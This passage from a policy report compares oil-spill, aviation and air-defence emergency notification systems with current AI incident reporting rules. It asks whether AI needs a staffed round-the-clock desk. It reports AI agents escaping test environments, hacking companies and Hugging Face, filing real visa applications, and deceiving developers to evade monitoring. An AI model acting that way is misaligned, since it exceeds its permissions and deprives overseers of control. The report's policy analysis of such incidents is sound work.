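This arrangement was still in the regulations in December 2025, when CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal rules, last checked the text. President Trump proposed closing the Board, but Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). In June, soon after a leak at a West Virginia chemical plant killed two workers, the administration still wanted to close it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters*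 (2026). If the Board closed, a company could still report a spill to the National Response Center, but one fewer body would investigate why it happened.

### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

The oil spill at Marshall shows that a relay can do little until the company recognises that it has an accident. At 17:58 on Sunday 25 July 2010, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge split open in a wetland. The NTSB's investigation report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), describes the next day almost minute by minute.

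Alarms went off at once in Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, Alberta. The staff were shutting the line down at the time and blamed the alarms on column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full. They restarted the line at 04:04 and again at 07:20. During the first restart, one operator said the line might be leaking, but colleagues still blamed column separation. The two restarts pumped about 683,000 gallons of oil, 81% of the total release, into the broken pipe.

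People in Marshall had noticed the smell much earlier, and the first call to the 911 emergency line came at 21:25 on Sunday. Firefighters searched for a gas leak with detectors that were unlikely to react to crude oil unless they were very close to it. The firefighters found nothing and left at 22:54. Seven more callers reported the smell over the next 14 hours, but dispatchers told them that the fire department had already investigated. Nobody at the fire department or the 911 desk called Enbridge.

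At 10:16 on Monday, Enbridge's regional manager told the control room that a rupture was unlikely, in part because "We haven't had any phone calls." People had called, but their calls had gone to a desk with no working link to the company. The dispatchers had also treated each new call as a repeat of one they had already dealt with, although the continued calls were evidence that the problem had not gone away. Recipients complained about duplicate notices in the 2005 survey and want one notice per event, but the desk still needs to count the calls about each event.

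A gas company worker finally found oil in a creek and called Enbridge at 11:17. Enbridge began closing valves within five minutes, and its own staff confirmed the oil at 11:41. The company first called the National Response Center at 13:09 on 26 July. (The NTSB's report misprints the date of that call as the 25th.) The caller spent about six minutes on hold, tried again at 13:23, and waited again before reporting the spill at 13:33.

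| Stage | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge fails to recognise the rupture | 17:58, 25 July | 11:17, 26 July | 17 h 19 min |
| Enbridge confirms the oil and has yet to call | 11:17 | 13:09 | 1 h 52 min |
| Enbridge tries to get through to the center | 13:09 | 13:33 | 24 min |
| The center finishes notifying 16 agencies | 13:33 | 13:49 | 16 min |
| The first EPA coordinator reaches the spill | 13:49 | 16:32 | 2 h 43 min |

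The center accounts for at most 40 minutes, or about 3%, of a delay of more than 22 and a half hours. The time on hold was still a failure, and the 2005 survey had already warned of it. A company reporting several hundred thousand gallons of oil in a river should not have had to call twice. By then the valves had been closed for nearly two hours, so the wait did not add to the leak, but it let oil that had already escaped travel further downstream.

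The relay itself worked. An EPA official in Chicago was checking the report by about 13:40, so the center had probably telephoned the EPA before sending the other notices. By 13:51 the official was asking two coordinators to go to Marshall.

Enbridge and its critics disagreed about whether the company had reported late. Federal rules required pipeline companies to report spills of more than five gallons "at the earliest practicable moment" after discovery, according to the Associated Press (2010). Mark Schauer, a member of Congress from Michigan, argued that Enbridge had broken the rules, while the company said it had met its legal duties and had not confirmed the spill until about 11:30. Waiting for confirmation does not explain the whole delay. Enbridge made its first call 88 minutes after its own staff had seen the oil, and a crew was laying absorbent booms across the creek an hour before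 that call. Someone in an office could have called during that time. An earlier call would have brought the coordinator sooner, but the two restarts had already happened.

More went wrong after the relay. The first coordinator to arrive saw one vacuum truck at a road crossing and no boom on the downstream side. The two specialist contractors in Enbridge's response plan were based in Minneapolis and near Houston. One reached Marshall on 27 July after a 10- to 11-hour drive, and the other arrived on the 29th. EPA coordinators gave Enbridge the names of local firms that could come sooner, which illustrates why it helps to appoint in advance someone who knows the area.

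The federal pipeline regulator had approved Enbridge's response plan within two weeks of receiving it. The equivalent of one and a half full-time employees oversaw about 450 such plans. By July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

### East Palestine, Ohio, 2023

A Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine at about 20:54 on 3 February 2023, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. The fire department was on its way within minutes, but local responders lacked a vital piece of information. According to The Allegheny Front, a regional environmental news outlet, firefighters set up their command post 400 feet from the wreck, inside the danger zone, and sprayed large amounts of water on a fire that kept growing.

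Responders to the Norfolk Southern derailment in Ohio did not at first know what was burning. Within minutes, the town's dispatchers called the railway to ask for the train's consist, a list of its cars and what they carried. An NTSB investigator called such a list "a game changer" in a hazardous materials emergency, because firefighters can use it to work out how far back to stand and whether water will help. The railway was slow to send it. Until it arrived, firefighters worked closer to the fire than guidance recommended, and the delay increased exposure for both responders and the public, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB criticizes decisions in the Ohio Norfolk Southern derailment, pushes reforms*.

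This failure occurred outside the National Response Center. The fire department already knew about the derailment and needed the cargo list, which the center's watch officer did not have. Even if Norfolk Southern had called the center as soon as the train derailed, the firefighters would still have been waiting unless the railway also provided the list. Relaying it through Washington would then have been slower than giving it directly to the dispatchers who were already on the telephone.

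Other failures came before and after that call for information. NTSB (2024) lists the delayed consist as one of several safety issues. Others were trackside monitors that did not diagnose the hot bearing in time and poor emergency training for volunteer firefighters. The training matters because a list of chemicals is of limited use to a crew that hasn't learned how to respond to them.

To address the missing list, the NTSB recommended that the federal regulator require railways to send the consist to emergency responders immediately after any incident involving hazardous materials, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *2023 East Palestine Train Derailment* (2024). This would be a second duty to notify, separate from the call to the National Response Center.

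## Aviation accident lines and standing calls

Aviation in the United States relies on two kinds of emergency telephone line, both called hotlines. Aircraft operators use one to report accidents to the NTSB, so that investigators can find out why they happened. The other is a conference call that air traffic controllers, the military and many other agencies keep open at all hours, so that they can act while an event is still under way.

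### Calling the investigators

*Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (49 CFR part 830) requires operators to notify the nearest NTSB office immediately, by the fastest means available. It defines an accident as an event between boarding and leaving the aircraft that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft.

Section 830.5 also lists serious incidents that operators must report even if nobody is hurt. They include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, a mid-air collision, a pilot too ill to fly and an airliner landing on a taxiway. An operator must also call about an overdue aircraft that it believes has had an accident.

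An expensive repair does not by itself make an event reportable. Under the rule, neither the failure of a single engine nor damage to the landing gear counts as substantial damage. But an operator must call if parts of a turbine fly out anywhere except through the exhaust, presumably because fragments can pierce a fuel tank or the cabin.

The word "immediately" is somewhat inexact, because an operator may not know at first that it has had an accident. One test of a serious injury is a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days of the injury. Suppose a passenger hits her head in turbulence on a Monday, goes home, and enters hospital on Saturday evening with no other qualifying injury. Unless her doctors predict a long stay, the airline can't be sure the flight was an accident until the following Monday evening.

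Section 830.6 lists what the caller should report: the aircraft and its operator, the pilot's name, the time, the route, the position, the weather, the damage, and how many people were aboard and how many died or were seriously injured. The caller should also report any explosives, radioactive materials or other dangerous cargo. The caller gives only the details available, and the list does not include the cause. The NTSB asks airlines to send a fuller form within one or two hours of the first notice, but this is voluntary.

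The operator must also preserve the wreckage, the cargo and all records, including the flight and voice recorders, until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Before then, people may disturb the wreckage only to free someone, to prevent further damage to it or to protect the public. Anyone who has to move it should, if possible, sketch or photograph it first. The call is urgent even after the crash is over because rain and clean-up crews can destroy evidence within hours, and a voice recorder left running can record over the accident. An AI developer would have the same problem with activity logs that its systems delete on a schedule.

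The operator files a written report within ten days of an accident, or after seven days if an overdue aircraft is still missing. Crew members attach their own statements. After a serious incident, the operator files a report only if the NTSB asks for one.

Other countries separate urgent reports from slower ones differently. In Australia, operators must report the most serious events to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau as soon as reasonably practicable, then follow up with a written report within 72 hours. In the European Union, Regulation 996/2010 requires the people involved in an accident or serious incident to notify the national investigators without delay. A separate law, Regulation 376/2014, sets 72-hour limits for reporting a much wider range of safety problems. A pilot has 72 hours to report a problem to the airline, and the airline has another 72 hours to tell the authority,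 so the authority may lawfully hear about it six days later. That would be too slow for an emergency, but the authorities collect these reports mainly to find patterns.

### What the watch officer sets in motion

The NTSB's Response Operations Center can learn of an accident from sources other than the operator. In slides about rail accidents, the NTSB (2023) lists a fire department, a union, a journalist and the National Response Center among the possible callers. A duty officer then contacts the railway, its dispatchers and the people in charge at the scene, and the agency decides whether to send anyone.

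The size of the NTSB's response varies widely. According to an NTSB presentation (2022), investigators may collect data without visiting the site. One regional investigator usually goes to a small-aircraft crash that has killed one or two people. For a major accident, the agency sends a "go-team" of 10 to 30 people, including one of its board members. Specialists take turns on the go-team roster and must be reachable at any hour while on it. The team sets up a command post near the site, most often in a hotel, and typically stays for four to ten days, according to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident*.

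A photograph published by Informa Markets shows two NTSB watch officers arranging to send a team to a hot-air balloon crash near Lockhart, Texas, that killed 16 people. A press officer beside them is on the telephone to the agency's travel agents. It was too late to help the people in the balloon, and the staff's job was to get investigators to the site while the evidence was fresh. The NTSB puts rescue first, telling emergency crews to contact its watch officer after they have finished their life-saving work.

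The accident line can help prevent the next accident, sometimes quickly. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued a preliminary report and urgent recommendations 41 days later, on 11 March. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, has since permanently closed the helicopter route involved (FAA, 2025). The closure protects later passengers, but only a message that reached a pilot or controller before the collision could have helped the people on the two aircraft.

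### Four hijackings

When terrorists hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001, the FAA already had a desk staffed around the clock. This desk, the Washington Operations Center, had opened in 1970, according to Kraus in *Looking Back on 9/11*. But the agency had no quick way to pass information from its controllers to the military.

The NTSB defers to law enforcement when it finds evidence of a crime, but only the military had aircraft that might stop an airliner in flight. The 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks, described the official procedure for requesting military help. A controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the news up to FAA headquarters. A hijack coordinator there would call the Pentagon's command centre, which would seek approval from the office of the Secretary of Defense. The order would then go down through NORAD, the American and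 Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace. The fighters were only supposed to follow the hijacked aircraft from five miles behind. The procedure assumed that the aircraft would stay easy to identify and that there would be time for all these calls.

The table uses the Commission's times, rounded to the minute. The air defenders are the staff of NORAD's north-eastern sector, who could launch the fighters.

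| Flight | FAA staff suspect a hijacking | Air defenders learn of it | Crash | Warning before the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 08:25 | 08:38 | 08:47 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 08:55 | 09:03 | 09:03 | None |
| American 77 | 09:21 | 09:34, as a missing aircraft | 09:38 | Under 4 minutes |
| United 93 | 09:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 | None |

The longest warning the military received of a hijacking on 11 September 2001 came from Boston controllers who bypassed the procedure and contacted it directly. FAA headquarters heard about American 11 at 08:32 but did not call the Pentagon to request fighters. The controllers tried a fighter base in Atlantic City, not knowing that it no longer kept fighters on alert, and then reached the air defenders, who first asked whether this was an exercise.

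The other failures had different causes. When a manager in New York tried to report United 175, regional managers were already discussing a hijacking and refused to be disturbed. *Special Section*, a monograph in the Rutgers Law Review, also attributes that failure to the agency's preoccupation with American 11. It attributes the failure over American 77 to the loss of radar and radio contact. The air defenders learned that American 77 was missing only because they happened to call an FAA centre in Washington about another aircraft.

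Neither explanation fits United 93. A controller in Cleveland heard the hijacker announce a bomb at 09:32, and FAA headquarters knew two minutes later. At 09:36 Cleveland asked the FAA's national command centre whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base. The command centre replied that people much higher up had to decide. When the command centre asked headquarters about fighters at 09:49, the person on the line said that "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with this flight.

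One message that did get through contained a damaging mistake. At 09:21 an FAA caller told the air defenders that American 11 was still flying and heading for Washington, although it had hit the World Trade Center more than half an hour before. Fighters took off from Virginia to intercept it, but headed out over the ocean because of a separate confusion over their flight plan. They were about 150 miles away when American 77 struck the Pentagon.

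Better notice might still not have stopped the attacks. The fighters sent after American 11 were 153 miles from New York and took seven minutes to get airborne after receiving the order. United 93 is the more informative case, because the fighters from Virginia were already in the air. A call at 09:34 would have given them 29 minutes before the aircraft crashed, but they did not have permission to shoot. Their commander expressly told them this shortly after 10:10, at about the same time as the Vice President gave the authorisation. By then the passengers had already forced the hijackers to crash the aircraft in Pennsylvania. A direct line would have given earlier notice, but the people answering it also needed to know in advance what they were allowed to do.

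The FAA, the White House and the Pentagon each tried to bring everyone together that morning by setting up a conference call between about 09:20 and 09:30. The Commission found that, at least until 10:00, none of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department. Operators at the Pentagon had trouble with their equipment and struggled to find secure numbers for the FAA. An FAA representative joined the Pentagon call at 10:17, after the last crash, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the agency's decision-makers.

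### A call that stays open

After the 9/11 attacks, the FAA created the Domestic Events Network, a permanently open conference call. Zinser (2006), the transport department's acting inspector general, found in *Results of OIG Investigation of 9/11 Commission Staff Referral* that the FAA previously had five separate procedures for telling the military about a suspicious aircraft, all indirect. Controllers must now report directly to the network. NORAD, its north-eastern air defence sector and the Department of Homeland Security are among those that monitor it continuously.

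The FAA's standing orders (*Section 4. Supplemental Duties*) require all the centres that control long-distance traffic, and every air traffic facility in the Washington region, to take part in the network. Other facilities join for particular events, such as a presidential visit, and a facility without a dedicated line can dial a free number. Flying's *Security in the NAS* reports more than 100 agencies on the network. According to Calvert's *FAA Special Operations*, the FAA also has teams of security coordinators for the network and for NORAD.

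The main benefit of a standing call is that a controller speaks once and the people who can act hear it at the same moment. CBS News' *Scrambling To Prevent Another 9/11* described how this worked in the first year. A non-commissioned officer in NORAD's operations centre in Colorado listened to FAA conversations from across the country. If he heard signs of trouble, staff began preparing to launch fighters without waiting for a call.

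The FAA runs the network on "a need to share versus a need to know", so nobody may use it for classified information or to give the president's exact location. Mistakes also reach everyone on the network at once. In June 2004 the governor of Kentucky flew to Washington for President Reagan's funeral in an aircraft whose transponder, the device that transmits its identity and altitude, was not working. The FAA wrongly said over the network that the transponder was working and only the altitude reading was missing. Its staff also failed to recognise an unidentified radar echo as the governor's aircraft. According to Zinser, these errors contributed to the evacuation of the Capitol.

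A watch officer at a relay desk can question a caller before passing a notice on. On a standing call, listeners hear the raw report, which is faster but leaves each of them to judge it. The extra speed justifies this when a suspicious aircraft is a few minutes from Washington, but not for most oil spills. Standing calls also mean more false alarms. CBS counted 462 fighter launches between the September 11 attacks and the following June, against 67 in the same period a year earlier. Much of that rise must reflect the country's nervousness after the attacks rather than better telephone links, but fighters were being sent after small private aircraft that had strayed off course.

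Four of the five procedures that predated the network were still in force in 2006, and Zinser recommended that the FAA eliminate any that conflicted with or duplicated the new one. Otherwise, someone in an emergency could have followed the wrong procedure because it was still in force.

### The dead line to the Pentagon

A dedicated line can also fail without anyone at one end noticing. The Defense Department maintained a direct line between the control tower at the Pentagon's helicopter pad and the tower at Reagan National Airport. The line stopped working in March 2022, during construction of a new tower at the Pentagon, according to the House Oversight Committee's *The DCA Incident* (2025). The FAA found out only after 1 May 2025, more than three years later.

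On that day, controllers at Reagan National told two airliners to abandon their landings because of an Army helicopter near the Pentagon. One airliner and the helicopter came within 0.4 miles horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. The FAA learned that the line did not work when it looked into the event, and Franklin McIntosh, a senior FAA air traffic official, told a Senate committee about it on 14 May. The Army had already paused its flights, and McIntosh said that they would not resume from the Pentagon until the line was fixed.

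It is not clear that a working line would have prevented the near-miss. Senator Ted Cruz said that the fault may have contributed (Funk, 2025, *Military and civilian air traffic controllers in Washington have a hotline*). But the towers could still reach each other by ordinary telephone, and the Army told the House committee that a substitute line had left no gap in operations. The U.S. Army's *Army completes review of May 1 DCA flight event* attributed the first aborted landing to how Reagan National's tower had spaced its traffic, and the second to conflicting data. The NTSB's preliminary findings, reported by KVIA, fit part of that account. The helicopter's pilots had agreed their landing plans with the tower, which left a gap for them between two airliners, but controllers at another facility then put an airliner into that gap. The helicopter also tried to land without clearance from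 the Pentagon's controller and had to circle again.

The history of the line is more worrying than its role on that day. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told Funk that the FAA's ignorance was troublesome, but he was unsure what the line was for when controllers had other telephones. In testimony reported by CNN (2025), McIntosh said it allowed "immediate notification to the controllers" and called ordinary telephones a last resort. If both descriptions are fair, the towers needed the line only in rare emergencies, and equipment like that can break unnoticed. The Defense Department was responsible for maintaining it, and the FAA, which also depended on it, evidently had no routine that would have revealed the fault.

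A routine test would have taken little effort. If a controller at each end had picked up the line at the start of every eight-hour shift, the fault could have stayed hidden for eight hours at most, instead of about 38 months. The Domestic Events Network needs such a test less, because people use it every day and would soon notice if it went silent. A standing call for AI emergencies might go unused for months, which would make it more like the Pentagon line.

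Repairs were slow even after the fault became national news. From 1 July 2025 the two towers had a new written agreement on helicopter flights, but the FAA said on 30 July that flights from the Pentagon had not resumed. In December the House committee listed a new hotline among the measures the Defense Department had expedited, but did not say when it entered service.

The backup needs testing too. Avi-Go's *Radio Failures Preceded Marine One Near-Miss at DCA, NTSB Records Show* reports that the same tower was supposed to get three minutes' notice before the president's helicopter took off, but controllers complained that they weren't getting it. The tower and the helicopter squadron agreed on an alternative procedure. Five days later, an attempt to use it failed before a near-miss, when the tower did not receive the helicopter's first radio call and could not make out the second. The FAA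 later found that the hardware had inadequate line-of-sight coverage of the take-off area, and moved the radios.

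## Who receives urgent AI incident reports now

The United States and the European Union have several channels for reporting AI incidents, but none of them appears to have its own telephone line or duty officer. California and the EU take written reports, mostly due within days. The White House has demanded immediate notice, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a desk to receive it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has staff on duty at night, but they handle cyber attacks in general.

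| Channel | Who receives the notice | Deadline | Means | On duty at night? | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, ordinary incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Web portal | None apparent | Pass the report to other state or federal bodies |
| California, imminent danger | An authority suited to the incident, such as the police | 24 hours | Left to the developer | Depends on the authority | Use its ordinary powers |
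| New York and Illinois, from early 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours | No telephone line apparent | None apparent | Laws not yet in force |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Written report | None apparent | Investigate; the Commission can restrict a model |
| White House task force | No desk announced | "Immediately" | Still being designed | None apparent | Consequences unspecified |
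| CISA, for cyber attacks | CISA's operations center | 1 hour for federal civilian agencies, voluntary for others | Telephone, e-mail or web form | Yes | Give technical help to the victim |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours.

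Ordinary reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a web portal. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has a link and a QR code that developers and members of the public can use to report confidentially. Large developers use the same portal to send periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. The page lists no telephone number, duty officer or deadline for reporting incidents.

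The omission is curious because the same office runs the California State Warning Center, whose staff take telephone reports of chemical spills day and night. They already know how to take an urgent notice, but the AI page does not direct developers to them.

SB 53 requires the developer to send the 24-hour notice to an authority suited to the incident, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services. This works well if the danger is to a known place, because the notice goes to local police who can act on it rather than to a web portal. But the developer has to choose the responder, whereas the National Response Center's watch officer does this for a company reporting an oil spill. If an AI agent were interfering with the computers of a hospital in another state, an engineer in San Francisco would have to work out whom to call.

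Few incidents are likely to reach either deadline, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
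- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that already meet this definition. If thieves copied the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon, the theft would not count under the first item until somebody was hurt. A nuclear plant, by comparison, has four hours to report a cyber attack that could have damaged its safety functions.

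According to GovAI, California officials said that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta found no breakout so far that clearly met it. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators.

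Laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours at the beginning of 2027, but they use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, so the change won't affect events outside that definition. New York's governor announced in December 2025 that the state would create an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to oversee AI developers. Neither state appears to have published a telephone line for these reports.

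All three laws require developers to report incidents, but developers may not know about an incident involving a model that anyone can download. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises this problem in response to New York's new rules. It cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. The first person to notice such an attack would probably be a victim, and California's portal would at least accept a report from that person.

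### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, turns this phrase into numbers. The version published in July 2025 gives a developer the following times to send an initial report:

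- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.
- 10 days for a death.
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment.

If the incident is unresolved after the initial report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

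Like the American nuclear rules, the code sets different deadlines for different kinds of incident. A breach must be reported sooner than a death, presumably because it can keep spreading while the developer writes the report. But the code's deadlines are much longer. A European developer has 48 hours to report the most urgent kind of incident, while an American nuclear plant has eight hours to report the least urgent kind of event that requires a telephone call.

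The reporting period also starts only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the victim notices an attack. For example, if a water company finds an intruder in its control system on 1 March and the system fails permanently that day, but the developer does not trace the intruder to its agent until 20 March, the initial report would be due on 22 March, three weeks after the failure.

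OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. According to Fischer and Presta, it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and serious harm to property, and the intrusion arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

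The AI Office is nonetheless a stronger recipient than California's portal, because the Act allows the Commission to demand information from a developer and, if necessary, make it restrict or withdraw a model. But these regulatory powers take weeks or months to use, and the AI Office does not appear to have anyone on duty at night who could help stop an attack.

### The federal guidance of October 2026

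On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. If the researchers are right, a desk that received a report of every escape would be busy, but most of these escapes seem to have gone unnoticed.

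NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must be intended to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. They can be implicit, so an agent can breach a limit that nobody wrote down. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company.

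"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If an agent follows commands that a stranger hid in a web page, the agencies treat the agent as instructed and do not regard the event as primarily a control incident. The category therefore covers only cases where the agent exceeded its limits on its own. However, an engineer who has just seen an agent copy files to an unknown server may not be able to tell for days whether somebody instructed it to.

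The guidance also covers near-misses, in which a control incident could have happened but didn't. For example, engineers might discover that someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, but that no agent had used the connection.

In the guidance, an AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. The break-in at Hugging Face was both. A human hacker's theft of a customer database is only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine without authorisation may cause a control incident without attacking any computer.

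CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* give federal civilian agencies one hour to report a cybersecurity incident, and make reporting voluntary for everyone else. A developer whose agent had broken into a company could call CISA's operations center at any hour and reach people who know how to respond to a hacked network. But the center was set up for cybersecurity incidents, so its staff might not know what to do about an agent that was sending false tips to the police, and the agent's developer would have no obvious reason to call.

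The agencies also describe control incidents inconsistently. In a press release, the NSA (2026) defined them as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent that broke out of its test environment but affected nothing outside the company would count under the guidance, but perhaps not under the press release. The guidance also sets no common threshold for how serious an incident must be. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. Two developers following the guidance could therefore reach different conclusions about the same event.

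The last three practices, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly", concern reporting. Practice 9, "Notify Government", would be most useful to a developer with an emergency if it gave the name and number of a federal desk. Neither the NSA's press release nor Johnson's account of the guidance includes these details, and the press release lists only a contact for journalists. The guidance probably could not have referred developers to a finished federal process for AI incidents, because the White House had assigned someone to design one only the day before.

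The guidance also recommends that developers create channels for affected third parties to report control incidents. These would help when the victims notice first, as the residents of Marshall did when they smelled Enbridge's oil. The guidance recommends drills that include reporting, which would quickly show whether staff know whom to call.

### The White House's demand for immediate notice

The White House's demand followed an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems, and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. A cybersecurity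 desk might never be told about a control incident like this one.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up in late September, then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to move quickly to remedy any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as an instruction to report rogue behaviour and immediately remedy it. This applies "immediately" to the remedy, whereas Hoefer's version applies it to the notice, and a regulation would have to settle which is meant. As reported, the demand also gives no reporting threshold, no starting point for the clock and no number to call.

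At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. According to Stan, the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards, usually at the user's request, so Michael's remit is wider than control incidents.

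The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so the process may have to rely on the accord that leading AI companies signed in September. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding". The task force also adopted its charter at the meeting, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

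In October the task force threatened unspecified consequences for developers that failed to report and resolve incidents. By November it had turned to incentives. At a closed meeting on 12 November, officials advised federal agencies to limit enforcement over cyber incidents for at least the next 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. They argued that the standards for taking action might be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing vital information. This account comes from one anonymous official, quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

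Attendees at the same meeting discussed how to persuade operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). As victims, these operators would know what had stopped working but might not know which model was responsible. One desk could take calls from both operators and developers, but its watch officers would need to ask developers different questions, because a developer would know what its agent had been doing but might not know whom it had harmed.

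A promise of leniency from federal agencies has some value, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue a company over what it had reported. The existing legal basis for sharing information about cyber threats is also uncertain, because the law behind it was due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

In mid-November, Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with AI companies, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. On 3 December, the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire outside auditors. They also set January dates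 for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Neither account of the deadlines mentions a date for the reporting process.

Auditors may find weaknesses before they cause an incident, and may later check whether a company reported what it should have. But they would not provide a government contact for an engineer to call during an incident.

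### Federal law and the bills in Congress

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that an AI agent has broken out, as Fischer and Presta noted on 30 November. Companies can therefore largely choose when to disclose such incidents. After Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

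Criminal law is of little help when an AI agent breaks into a computer without instructions. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. In such a case, there may be no person who intended the intrusion. A police force that received one of California's 24-hour notices might warn the victim but could struggle to find anyone to charge.

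Two bills on the subject, H.R. 9925 and one from Representative Moran, had not changed the federal position by the end of November. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

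## Does AI need such a centre? The argument step by step

The case for a round-the-clock AI desk depends on five premises:

1. Some AI incidents get worse within hours.
2. The developer, or somebody else, notices in time.
3. An outsider can then do something useful that the developer cannot.
4. The people who know about the incident call.
5. The gain is worth the cost, even if serious incidents are rare.

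The desk needs all five. For example, if nobody notices an incident for a month, it makes no difference whether the desk is open at night.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) argues for urgent notices by analogy with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens. A developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and always within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. It could then investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to strengthen their security.

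Ortega's main reason for the comparison is that the worst accidents in all these fields could kill thousands of people within months. That is a good reason for governments to take AI accidents seriously, but it justifies a round-the-clock desk only if somebody can also interrupt the accidents. One of Ortega's examples, the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, killed 583 people, and no call to accident investigators afterwards could have saved them, however prompt.

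### How fast the harm grows

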